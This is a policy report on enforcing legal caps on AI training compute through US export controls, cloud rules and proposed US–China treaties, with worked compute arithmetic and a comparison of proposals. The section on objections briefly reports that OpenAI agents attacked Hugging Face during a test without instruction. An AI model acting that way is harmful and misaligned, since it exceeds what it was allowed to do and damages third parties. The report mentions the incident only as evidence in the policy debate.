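# Can a legal cap on AI compute be enforced under export, cloud and industry rules?

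## What a compute cap is and which rules surround it

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power anyone may use, hold, sell or rent for artificial intelligence. The law either bans activity above the limit or requires a permit for it. "Compute" is the arithmetic that specialised chips perform to train an AI model (adjust its internal numbers using large amounts of data) or to run the finished model for users. The most demanding work happens in data centres, buildings that can hold many thousands of these chips and draw as much electricity as a town.

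Governments already have many rules about these chips and buildings, most of which they wrote to keep hardware away from rival states, police online crime or get factories built. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether regulators could enforce a cap through such rules, partly because they have different kinds of cap in mind.

### Caps and thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of compute that triggers duties such as reporting or testing. Unlike a cap, it does not forbid training above that amount. The EU's AI Act, for instance, attaches notification and testing duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), but a developer that meets those duties may still train a larger model. A 2023 executive order set a US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

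In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for thresholds, but their reasoning doesn't automatically extend to caps. They want regulators to use a threshold as an initial filter to find models worth examining, then test what those models can do to decide which safeguards to require. They call compute a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities and a cruder one for its risks. A crude proxy is tolerable in a threshold because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it loses some time and money on paperwork. Under a cap, the same mistake would prevent the developer from building the model. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary restrictions tied to a compute figure, provided that regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary, which gives some support to a cap with a permit system but very little to a flat ban.

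In practice, a licence requirement works like a threshold with a waiting time if the agency grants every application, and like a ban if it refuses them all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the limits in proposed AI treaties into "strict" ones, above which the activity is illegal, and "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or is monitored. Under this report's definitions, a licence requirement is a cap, because the activity is illegal without permission, while monitoring alone is a threshold.

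*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also uses "compute caps" in a narrower engineering sense, to mean physical limits on the links between chips that would stop anyone from connecting enough chips for a very large training run. Such limits are one possible way to enforce a legal cap, but the law could exist without them.

### What a law can limit

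The most direct target for a cap is the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total grows for as long as the chips work. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The total is closely related to how capable the resulting model will be, which is what worries people. But a regulator can't measure it from outside the building, and so depends on the plans and logs of the developer or the chips' owner.

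A law can instead limit speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One of the same treaty drafts would forbid clusters (groups of chips that work as one machine) faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. That is roughly the combined speed of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that most of these comparisons use as a yardstick. An inspector can check a speed limit by counting hardware. But total compute is speed multiplied by time, so a developer can stay under the limit and still complete a large run by training for longer.

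Caps on the stock of chips have come closest to taking effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which allotted most countries a fixed quantity of advanced American chips through 2027. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* put the allotment at nearly 50,000 H100s per country. The rule also set a limit for companies, which would have let a data-centre operator with national approval accumulate up to roughly 320,000 advanced chips over two years. The US government never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

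The same rule also limited sales volume. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, suppliers could ship up to about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year to any one recipient without a licence. Newer US rules limit rented computing power. Since November 2026, they have required a licence for advanced chips bound for a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute.

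Finally, an authority could cap the electricity a site may draw. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10 megawatts supports roughly 10,000 H100s, at about a kilowatt for each chip and its share of supporting equipment. US export guidance of May 2025 used 10 megawatts as a threshold for closer scrutiny of data centres. A building permit that permanently limited a site to 10 megawatts would cap its compute, but only loosely, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

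### From chips to FLOP

Laws about chips and laws about training runs use different units, so checking whether they are consistent requires a conversion. US export rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add steps (each step is two operations), multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.

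An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The main US control on AI chips applies from a TPP of 4,800, a threshold that a summary on Mondaq traces to the October 2023 rule. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the covered chips in a group.

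The November 2026 rule sets its limit at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Divided by 15,832, the exact figure for an H100, that is 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer GB200 equipment, according to the National Law Review, five racks are enough to exceed it. The arithmetic for a year of training runs as follows:

- 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at peak
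- 7.5 × 10^17 × 40% utilisation = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s in practice
- 3.0 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds = about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year

So a customer who rents exactly the permitted amount for a year, and does nothing else with it, falls just short of the EU's figure and far short of the largest models. The largest public estimate for a single run is roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though this is somewhat uncertain because it comes from outside analysts rather than the developer.

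| Size of run | Time on 758 H100s, 16-bit | Time on 758 H100s, 8-bit | H100s needed to finish in a year, 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | just under 13 months | about 6 months | about 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | about 8,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 53 years | 26 years | about 40,000 |

The least certain assumption is that the chips average 40% of their peak speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% is a conventional round figure for the speed they achieve. At 30%, the year's total falls to 7.1 × 10^24, and at 50% it rises to 1.2 × 10^25. Whether this customer stays under 10^25 therefore depends on how efficiently its engineers use the chips. The calculation also assumes that every chip works on a single job all year without breaking down.

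Precision matters more, because if the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the year, nearly double the EU figure, while their TPP stays the same. This is a realistic option, since the Chinese company DeepSeek did much of the training of its V3 model in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024. If a legislature passed matching caps in TPP and FLOP, they would stop matching as developers moved to shorter numbers. A statute that counts FLOP without naming a precision treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal.

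Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the abandoned country allotment as 790 million TPP. On the same assumptions, that much hardware performs about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a country that pooled its whole allotment could have matched the largest publicly estimated run in about ten months. A cap on how much hardware a country holds can therefore restrict trade strictly and still permit almost any single model.

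A cap must also define which operations count. The EU's text includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with the main training run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and never more than about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, so a cap that ignored it would now leave more compute uncounted than Heim and Koessler accepted.

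### Why regulators look to compute

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and can cross borders in seconds. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is different because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms supply it.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in one place, with heavy cooling and a large power connection. It is excludable because a supplier can keep someone from getting a physical chip, which is not possible with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and rate them on a common scale such as TPP. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one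 company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print such chips, and that three companies make the high-speed memory inside them.

Heim and Koessler also point out that a rule based on compute can apply before training begins, because a developer can estimate a run's compute in advance but can test a model only once it exists. Such a rule also spares small developers, since larger runs cost more and a high limit affects only those who can pay for them.

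These are good reasons, but they support some caps more than others. Detectability, excludability and concentrated supply are properties of hardware, so they all help to enforce a cap on chips sold or held. They help less with a cap on the total FLOP of a run, because the run happens inside hardware that its owner already has, and the owner can use the same racks to train a forbidden model and to serve a permitted one. Sastry and colleagues list compute caps among several possible means of enforcement but do not advocate a cap, and they note that they differ widely among themselves on which of these means, if any, would be desirable.

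### The rules already in place

Export licensing is the most developed of the surrounding bodies of law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under powers that Congress gave in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The controls serve national security and foreign policy, and BIS widened them in 2023 to cover chips useful for training AI with potential military applications. They apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or moves between parties within a foreign country. They also apply to foreign factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, a foreign data centre may now need permission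 for a new use of chips it installed long ago, according to a second summary in the National Law Review (2026). The rule does not cover a chip that goes from an American warehouse into an American data centre, since the chip has not left the country.

Cloud rules are much less extensive, and no single agency is in charge of them. They cover remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes former BIS guidance that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. The duties cloud companies do have often serve other purposes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions the information they must supply to help prevent the spread of child sexual abuse material, and it likens a possible AI regime to the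 identity checks that banks carry out against money laundering. Such checks are called know-your-customer (KYC) duties, and they require the supplier to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls it. Cloud rules apply late in a chip's life, when it is in use and training runs happen.

Industry-promoting rules have growth as their stated aim. Governments pay for chip factories at home and, as Sastry and colleagues note, subsidise compute for users outside the big technology companies. Under the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Commerce Department, which also houses the export-control agency, funds companies that build factories in the United States. Government instructions to planning authorities and electricity networks to speed up data centres also belong in this group. These rules apply at the factory, before a chip exists, and again when a data centre needs land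 and power. They give officials real leverage over the size of a site and a mandate to increase it.

As of December 2026, no major jurisdiction appears to forbid domestic training above a fixed amount of compute. Export law does not cover chips that stay in the country, promotional law encourages their use, and cloud duties have mostly served other purposes. The EU's compute threshold triggers duties, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses 10^26 operations to decide which developers owe disclosures. An early draft of a Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler describe, made training compute one test for "critical AI" that would need stronger safeguards. This finding rests on the best-known laws and drafts, and a limit in a smaller country's energy or licensing law could easily have gone unnoticed.

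### Where the positions part

Anyone who proposes a cap has to identify the legal authority for it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it express power over rented compute, but Congress has not passed it. BIS then issued the rule anyway, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the 2018 Act supports every part of it. People who read the existing statute broadly tend to see a cap as one more licence condition, while those who read it narrowly think a cap needs its own law, which is harder to get and to undo.

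A limit on compute can be lawful and still not last. The AI Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025. By May, a new administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the formal rescission followed in November 2026. The rule may have been dropped because it was badly designed, or because an agency will drop any volume limit that it has the power to remove and an industry opposes.

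Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much harder below this size. The American limit on rented compute corresponds to 758 H100s, less than a tenth of that. Enforcing a limit so low depends on sellers and data-centre owners keeping honest records about their customers, and on officials having the right and the staff to read them, rather than on satellites.

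The last point of division is measurement, which makes even supporters of compute rules uneasy. Better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, which is a reason to lower a fixed figure over time. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it, since cheaper computing brings smaller firms within its scope and models above the line may prove less dangerous than regulators feared. A badly set reporting threshold produces too many reports or too few, but each revision of a cap changes which models are legal to build, and companies that would gain from a higher cap will be involved when officials set it.

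## Two ways to make a cap binding: existing licensing law or a law of its own

People who want to limit AI compute disagree about which law should set the limit. Some would add a limit on quantity to the US export-licensing rules that BIS already enforces, because they fear that a new law would arrive too late. Others fear that export law would miss the American companies that train the largest models. They think a worthwhile limit needs a treaty between the United States and China, a statute in each country to carry it out, and inspectors inside the data centres. Several proposals borrow from both camps.

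### A number in the export rules

The case for existing law begins with how few companies there are to regulate. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, and want a separate treaty, but their account of the supply chain supports the case for existing law just as much. A rule that binds Nvidia and a handful of rivals covers most of the world market, apart from China's emerging chip industry.

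BIS also has a working licence system. An exporter of advanced chips must already work out each chip's TPP, identify the buyer and the destination, and apply for permission where the rules require it. Officials who wanted to add a ceiling could use the existing unit of measurement, application process and penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction.

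Finally, BIS can add a numerical limit by regulation, which is faster than going through Congress. The 2018 Act exempts export rules from most of the usual procedure, including the duty to publish a draft and wait for comments. BIS has already written several quantities into its rules, including the AI Diffusion Rule's country allotments and the November limit on rented compute. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the administration issued the rental limit amid a public outcry over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of redirecting chips to China. The same rule added licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

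Proposals for using this machinery vary. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends capping how many American chips China may buy and pegging their quality to the best that Chinese factories can make. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has more memory. That is about 40 times the allotment the Diffusion Rule would have given most countries, so a quantity limit would matter a good deal even if every sale looked harmless. Carnegie Endowment (2025) prefers to adjust licence terms country by country, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and to use chips as leverage in deals with undecided states. It also warns that leaning too far towards control would cut American companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development.

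Neither proposal would limit total AI compute. The AI Frontiers proposal would keep the United States at a fixed advantage in compute, so American compute could grow without limit as long as China's stayed behind. Both proposals would do very little for someone worried about the most powerful model in the world, wherever it is.

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that export law already restricts AI developers within the United States. By his account, US authorities use export controls to decide which American models go on general release, which stay off the market and which only approved users may have, partly because they suspect that entities in China would use the models to attack American infrastructure. He calls this a de facto licensing regime. If he is right, officials have constrained American developers without a new statute, but they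 have done so at the point of release. A compute cap is supposed to bind before a model exists, and controls on release would not stop a developer from training an enormous model and keeping it inside the company.

### Whether the United States could act alone

Relying on American licensing law makes more sense if America doesn't need China's consent. The usual objection to acting without China is that Chinese developers would overtake American ones. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this objection, having estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, also starts from the premise that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work.

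ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) disputes the premise, concluding that under limits on compute the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow closely after American ones. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and pick up research ideas from papers and gossip. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to follow. Each further step in capability also takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than the share suggests.

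80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives similar figures, putting China about six and a half months behind even though the United States has roughly 16 times its AI computing power. The two accounts make a one-sided limit look more feasible than the 2025 estimate did, but they support a slowdown better than a long halt. Chinese developers move faster when they can follow the American frontier (the most capable American models at any time). If that frontier stood still for several years, they could reach it through their own work, however slowly.

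### Throttling as a bargaining threat

In October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States should be prepared to threaten China with throttling to obtain a mutual deal on pacing. "Pacing" means choosing the speed of AI development so that it slows when institutions can't keep up, rather than stopping it altogether.

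The United States would make the threat, and China would face the consequences if it refused. Goldstein and Salib's central judgment about China is that it will not sign a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so a demand that China slow down while America keeps its lead would fail. A deal that bound both countries would avoid this problem, and the threat gives China a reason to prefer such a deal, because otherwise it would have to continue the race with less. In March 2025, after DeepSeek had released its r1 model, Goldstein and Salib made a gentler argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, calling international collaboration the rational American response.

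The supply of American compute is the obvious thing to restrict, because Chinese developers are short of chips and BIS controls both chip shipments and, since November, much of the renting of compute. A numerical limit suits this purpose better than a ban, since officials can lower it in steps as talks stall and raise it as China complies, which makes the threat more credible and easier to withdraw.

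There are good reasons to doubt that China would agree. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is narrowing the gap in models and adding power stations much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would cap China just as its advantages begin to matter. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American call for pacing as fearmongering, and the call did come with tighter export controls. This is consistent with Goldstein and Salib, who also expect China to reject any arrangement that preserves an American lead, but it suggests that China may see an offer of parity as a trick, particularly when it comes with a threat.

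China can also retaliate. GZERO Media reports that President Trump's 2025 trade war provoked massive and effective Chinese retaliation, after which he backed down and the two sides agreed a truce. The threat also has to withstand opposition from American industry. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, according to Lawfare, while several leading technology companies get less than 1% of their sales from the federal government.

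The case of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows how these pressures combine. After the US government blocked sales, Nvidia announced that it would resume applying for licences because the White House had assured it of approval. Rhodium Group reports that the administration described the reversal as a bargaining chip with China, and reads it as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure works. So the US has already used chip licences as leverage in a negotiation with China, but that negotiation was about trade.

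Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) presents American policy as a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls robustly. Goldstein and Salib's plan needs some of each. Enforcement has to be tight enough that throttling hurts, and Chinese leaders have to believe that Washington would lift the pressure in return for a deal. China is investing heavily in its own chips, so the threat probably weakens with each year Washington waits.

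### A treaty with limits of its own

The second camp thinks a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe shouldn't depend on a trade agency's discretion. They would state it explicitly as a limit on AI, bind every country that could break it, and assign someone to check compliance. Little of this has been drafted. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if no one works out the enforcement mechanisms beforehand.

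One early attempt is a treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. Its main provision is a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The treaty also includes emergency response plans, protection for whistleblowers, channels of communication between governments, a commitment to avoid an arms race, and negotiations towards an international enforcement agency.

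In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a much more detailed proposal for a treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so they want a halt until researchers have solved the problem, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Both countries would hold a veto, and a technical body under them would propose changes and coordinate inspections.

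The agreement sets two main limits on training. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's compute, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues call 10^22 the "Monitored Threshold", though it works as a cap with a permit system. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could exempt activities it judges safe, such as medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

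A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The developers of many of them have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and no government can recall those files. The agreement therefore lets people run the old models but forbids them to train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

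The agreement counts operations either as performed or as converted to 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its FLOP count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

Most of the remaining rules concern hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find, consolidate and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, under monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues hope that controls built into the chips will eventually replace some of the inspectors. They would also ban research aimed at more capable AI, because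 better methods would otherwise weaken the limits.

All this would still need a basis in each country's law. In the United States, two earlier laws could serve as precedents. A 1998 act applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. If the government had to take possession of chips, it could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

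The agreement's authors think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will to do so doesn't exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of the politics, arguing that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race and that secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race has not yet set in.

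### The proposed limits compared

Two proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path*, a later work by Miotti and several co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would license large training runs, forbid the very largest, and limit the speed of a cluster. The figures for both below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into hardware, chip registries with customer checks, and legal tools such as export controls and production quotas.

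| Proposal | Total FLOP: banned above | Total FLOP: permit or licence above | Cluster speed: banned above | Cluster size or speed: supervised above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | A level for the parties to agree | – | – | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25, as an example | – | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | – |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 | – | 16 H100s |
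| Miotti and co-authors (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The row for Al Ramiah and colleagues needs a caveat, because the two figures may be thresholds rather than strict limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues give them as examples of what regulatory proposals often cite, and write that crossing them brings closer scrutiny. However, Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a strict limit, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so Al Ramiah and colleagues may well have meant a strict limit in the earlier one.

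Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of the level at which the bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* begin. The largest run in public estimates, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need a licence under those two proposals but fall below their bans. It would be 500 times too large under Scher and colleagues' agreement. Even DeepSeek-V3, which they put at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed their limit. They chose this limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improve. They kept the same figures when they presented the paper at a conference in 2026.

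*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal both cap total compute at 10^27 FLOP, but *A Narrow Path* would restrict frontier companies much more because its speed limit takes effect before the cap does. A cluster at its maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s, running at 40% of peak, would need about four years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under Aguirre's speed limit, which is ten times higher, the same run would take less than five months.

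### Testing the 16-chip limit

The figure of 16 H100s looks extreme beside the others. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and it has roughly one forty-seventh of the computing power that the American rental limit allows. Whether the figure is sensible depends on how long the hardware would take to break the limits on training. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

- 16 × 990 trillion operations a second = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s at peak
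- 1.58 × 10^16 × 40% = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in practice
- 10^22 ÷ 6.3 × 10^15 = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ 6.3 × 10^15 = 160 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues use more aggressive assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation) and get 7.3 days and two years. Under either set of assumptions, the hardware limit does not enforce the permit requirement at 10^22, because anyone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could pass that level within three weeks and inspectors would have no routine way of knowing. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think models of that size pose minimal risk with current methods.

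The ban at 10^24 FLOP is better protected. A five-year training run would last longer than most AI chips stay in use, and even two years is a long time to continue an illegal run for a model that others surpassed in 2024. But this protection weakens as clusters grow. A hidden cluster of 80 H100s would finish the run in a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 758 H100s allowed under the rental limit could finish it in under six weeks.

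The post-training limit is the weakest of the three. Sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Someone could download an open model and train it past the legal limit in a rented office without ever owning enough hardware to have to declare it. Memory is some obstacle, because sixteen H100s hold about 1.3 terabytes, slightly less than the weights of DeepSeek-V3 alone need at 16 bits. But smaller models fit, and engineers have ways of training large ones with less memory. If the danger comes mainly from improving existing models, a threshold of 16 chips may be too high.

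Most people who look at the limit of 16 H100s think it is too low. One reader of the proposal calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest current training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, this reader suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would need some 50 years to match it even if training methods became ten times more efficient. The reply from the proposal's side was that the agreement forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than the reader's target, and that developers can now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

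The reply seems right. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a developer with 64 chips would reach 10^24 in about six months, so quadrupling the hardware allowance would defeat their ban at that level. The reader's tenfold margin for better methods is also thin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which would use up the margin in just over two years unless the research ban works. But the reply only moves the disagreement to the ban itself. Someone who thinks 10^24 is far too low has no reason to accept a limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues also concede that locating clusters probably becomes quite difficult below about 100 chips, yet they would even consider lowering the limit to eight.

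### Speed, durability and coverage

BIS can act within weeks, under authority it has or claims to have. Treaties can take years: according to Scher and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years has a strong reason to prefer BIS, whatever its limitations.

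An agency can lift a restriction as quickly as it imposed it. In the H20 case, an assurance about how officials would decide future applications was enough to reopen the market. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, neither Washington nor Beijing could raise a limit without the other's consent, and in the United States only Congress could repeal the statute behind it. But countries can withdraw from treaties. Two of the arms-control agreements that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, on anti-ballistic missiles and intermediate-range missiles, ended after the United States withdrew in 2002 and 2019. The domestic statute might last longer than the treaty.

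*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also points out that under a limit on training runs, compute can keep growing while both sides honour a pause. A country that then cheats or withdraws reaches the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start. If its stock of chips has doubled, a run that would have taken a year takes six months. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose a power to limit the annual production of AI chips. The first camp's tools could partly supply that power.

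The two approaches fit together in several places. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would grow out of today's export controls. Countries that could give verifiable assurances about how they use chips would get access to them, and even China would have a path to looser restrictions, which the present controls do not offer. According to the same paper, however, such restrictions encourage smuggling, rival supply chains and methods that need less compute. Scher and colleagues would also use export controls, with a presumption of denial for countries outside their agreement.

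Coverage is harder to reconcile. If the United States has 16 times China's AI computing power, a cap that binds only China applies to about 6% of the two countries' combined total. The rest includes the clusters where American companies train the world's most capable models, and most of those chips never leave the country. People who want a cap to stay ahead of China can accept that, but it leaves out nearly everything that people who fear the models themselves hoped to limit. Goldstein and Salib's plan has the same gap if it succeeds. China would agree to slow down only if America did too, and American officials would then have to restrict training inside the United States, for which they would probably need Congress.

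## The case against capping compute

A bill to limit AI training in the United States would face opponents who disagree with one another. President Trump and the chipmaker Nvidia think limits cost too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to slow AI development, but he would base the limit on what models can do rather than on how much compute was used to train them. Some founders and investors fear any such law would protect the companies that already have the most chips.

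### The cost to growth and American influence

Trump objects to slowing AI development because he thinks so much is at stake. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that he had called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first call for slower development, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Anyone who believes this will reject a limit that carries even a small risk of losing the lead.

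David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser, calls a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He argues that models would wait in line for approval, as drugs and aircraft do for years, and that China would win the AI race in the meantime. Sacks was attacking tests before release, but a cap with a permit system would create the same queue. A flat ban above a fixed amount of compute would not, because developers would have nothing to apply for.

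In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry but said the evidence fell far short of justifying the alarm. More evidence came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the attack as a warning of something far worse, but he concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The attack is therefore unlikely to have convinced Sacks that the alarm is justified.

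The objection about China is stronger when a law binds only American companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out that Chinese companies have published new flagship models nearly every month this year, some up to 30 times cheaper to use than American ones. One of these, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. But a single index is weak evidence that China would keep up under an American cap, especially if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers depend on following American ones. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months most of the time.

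Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. He argues that when Washington limits sales, Chinese developers buy from Huawei and other local suppliers, which then have the revenue to improve their chips, and programmers write software for those chips. Eventually China would no longer need American chips, and Washington could no longer restrict China's compute by withholding them.

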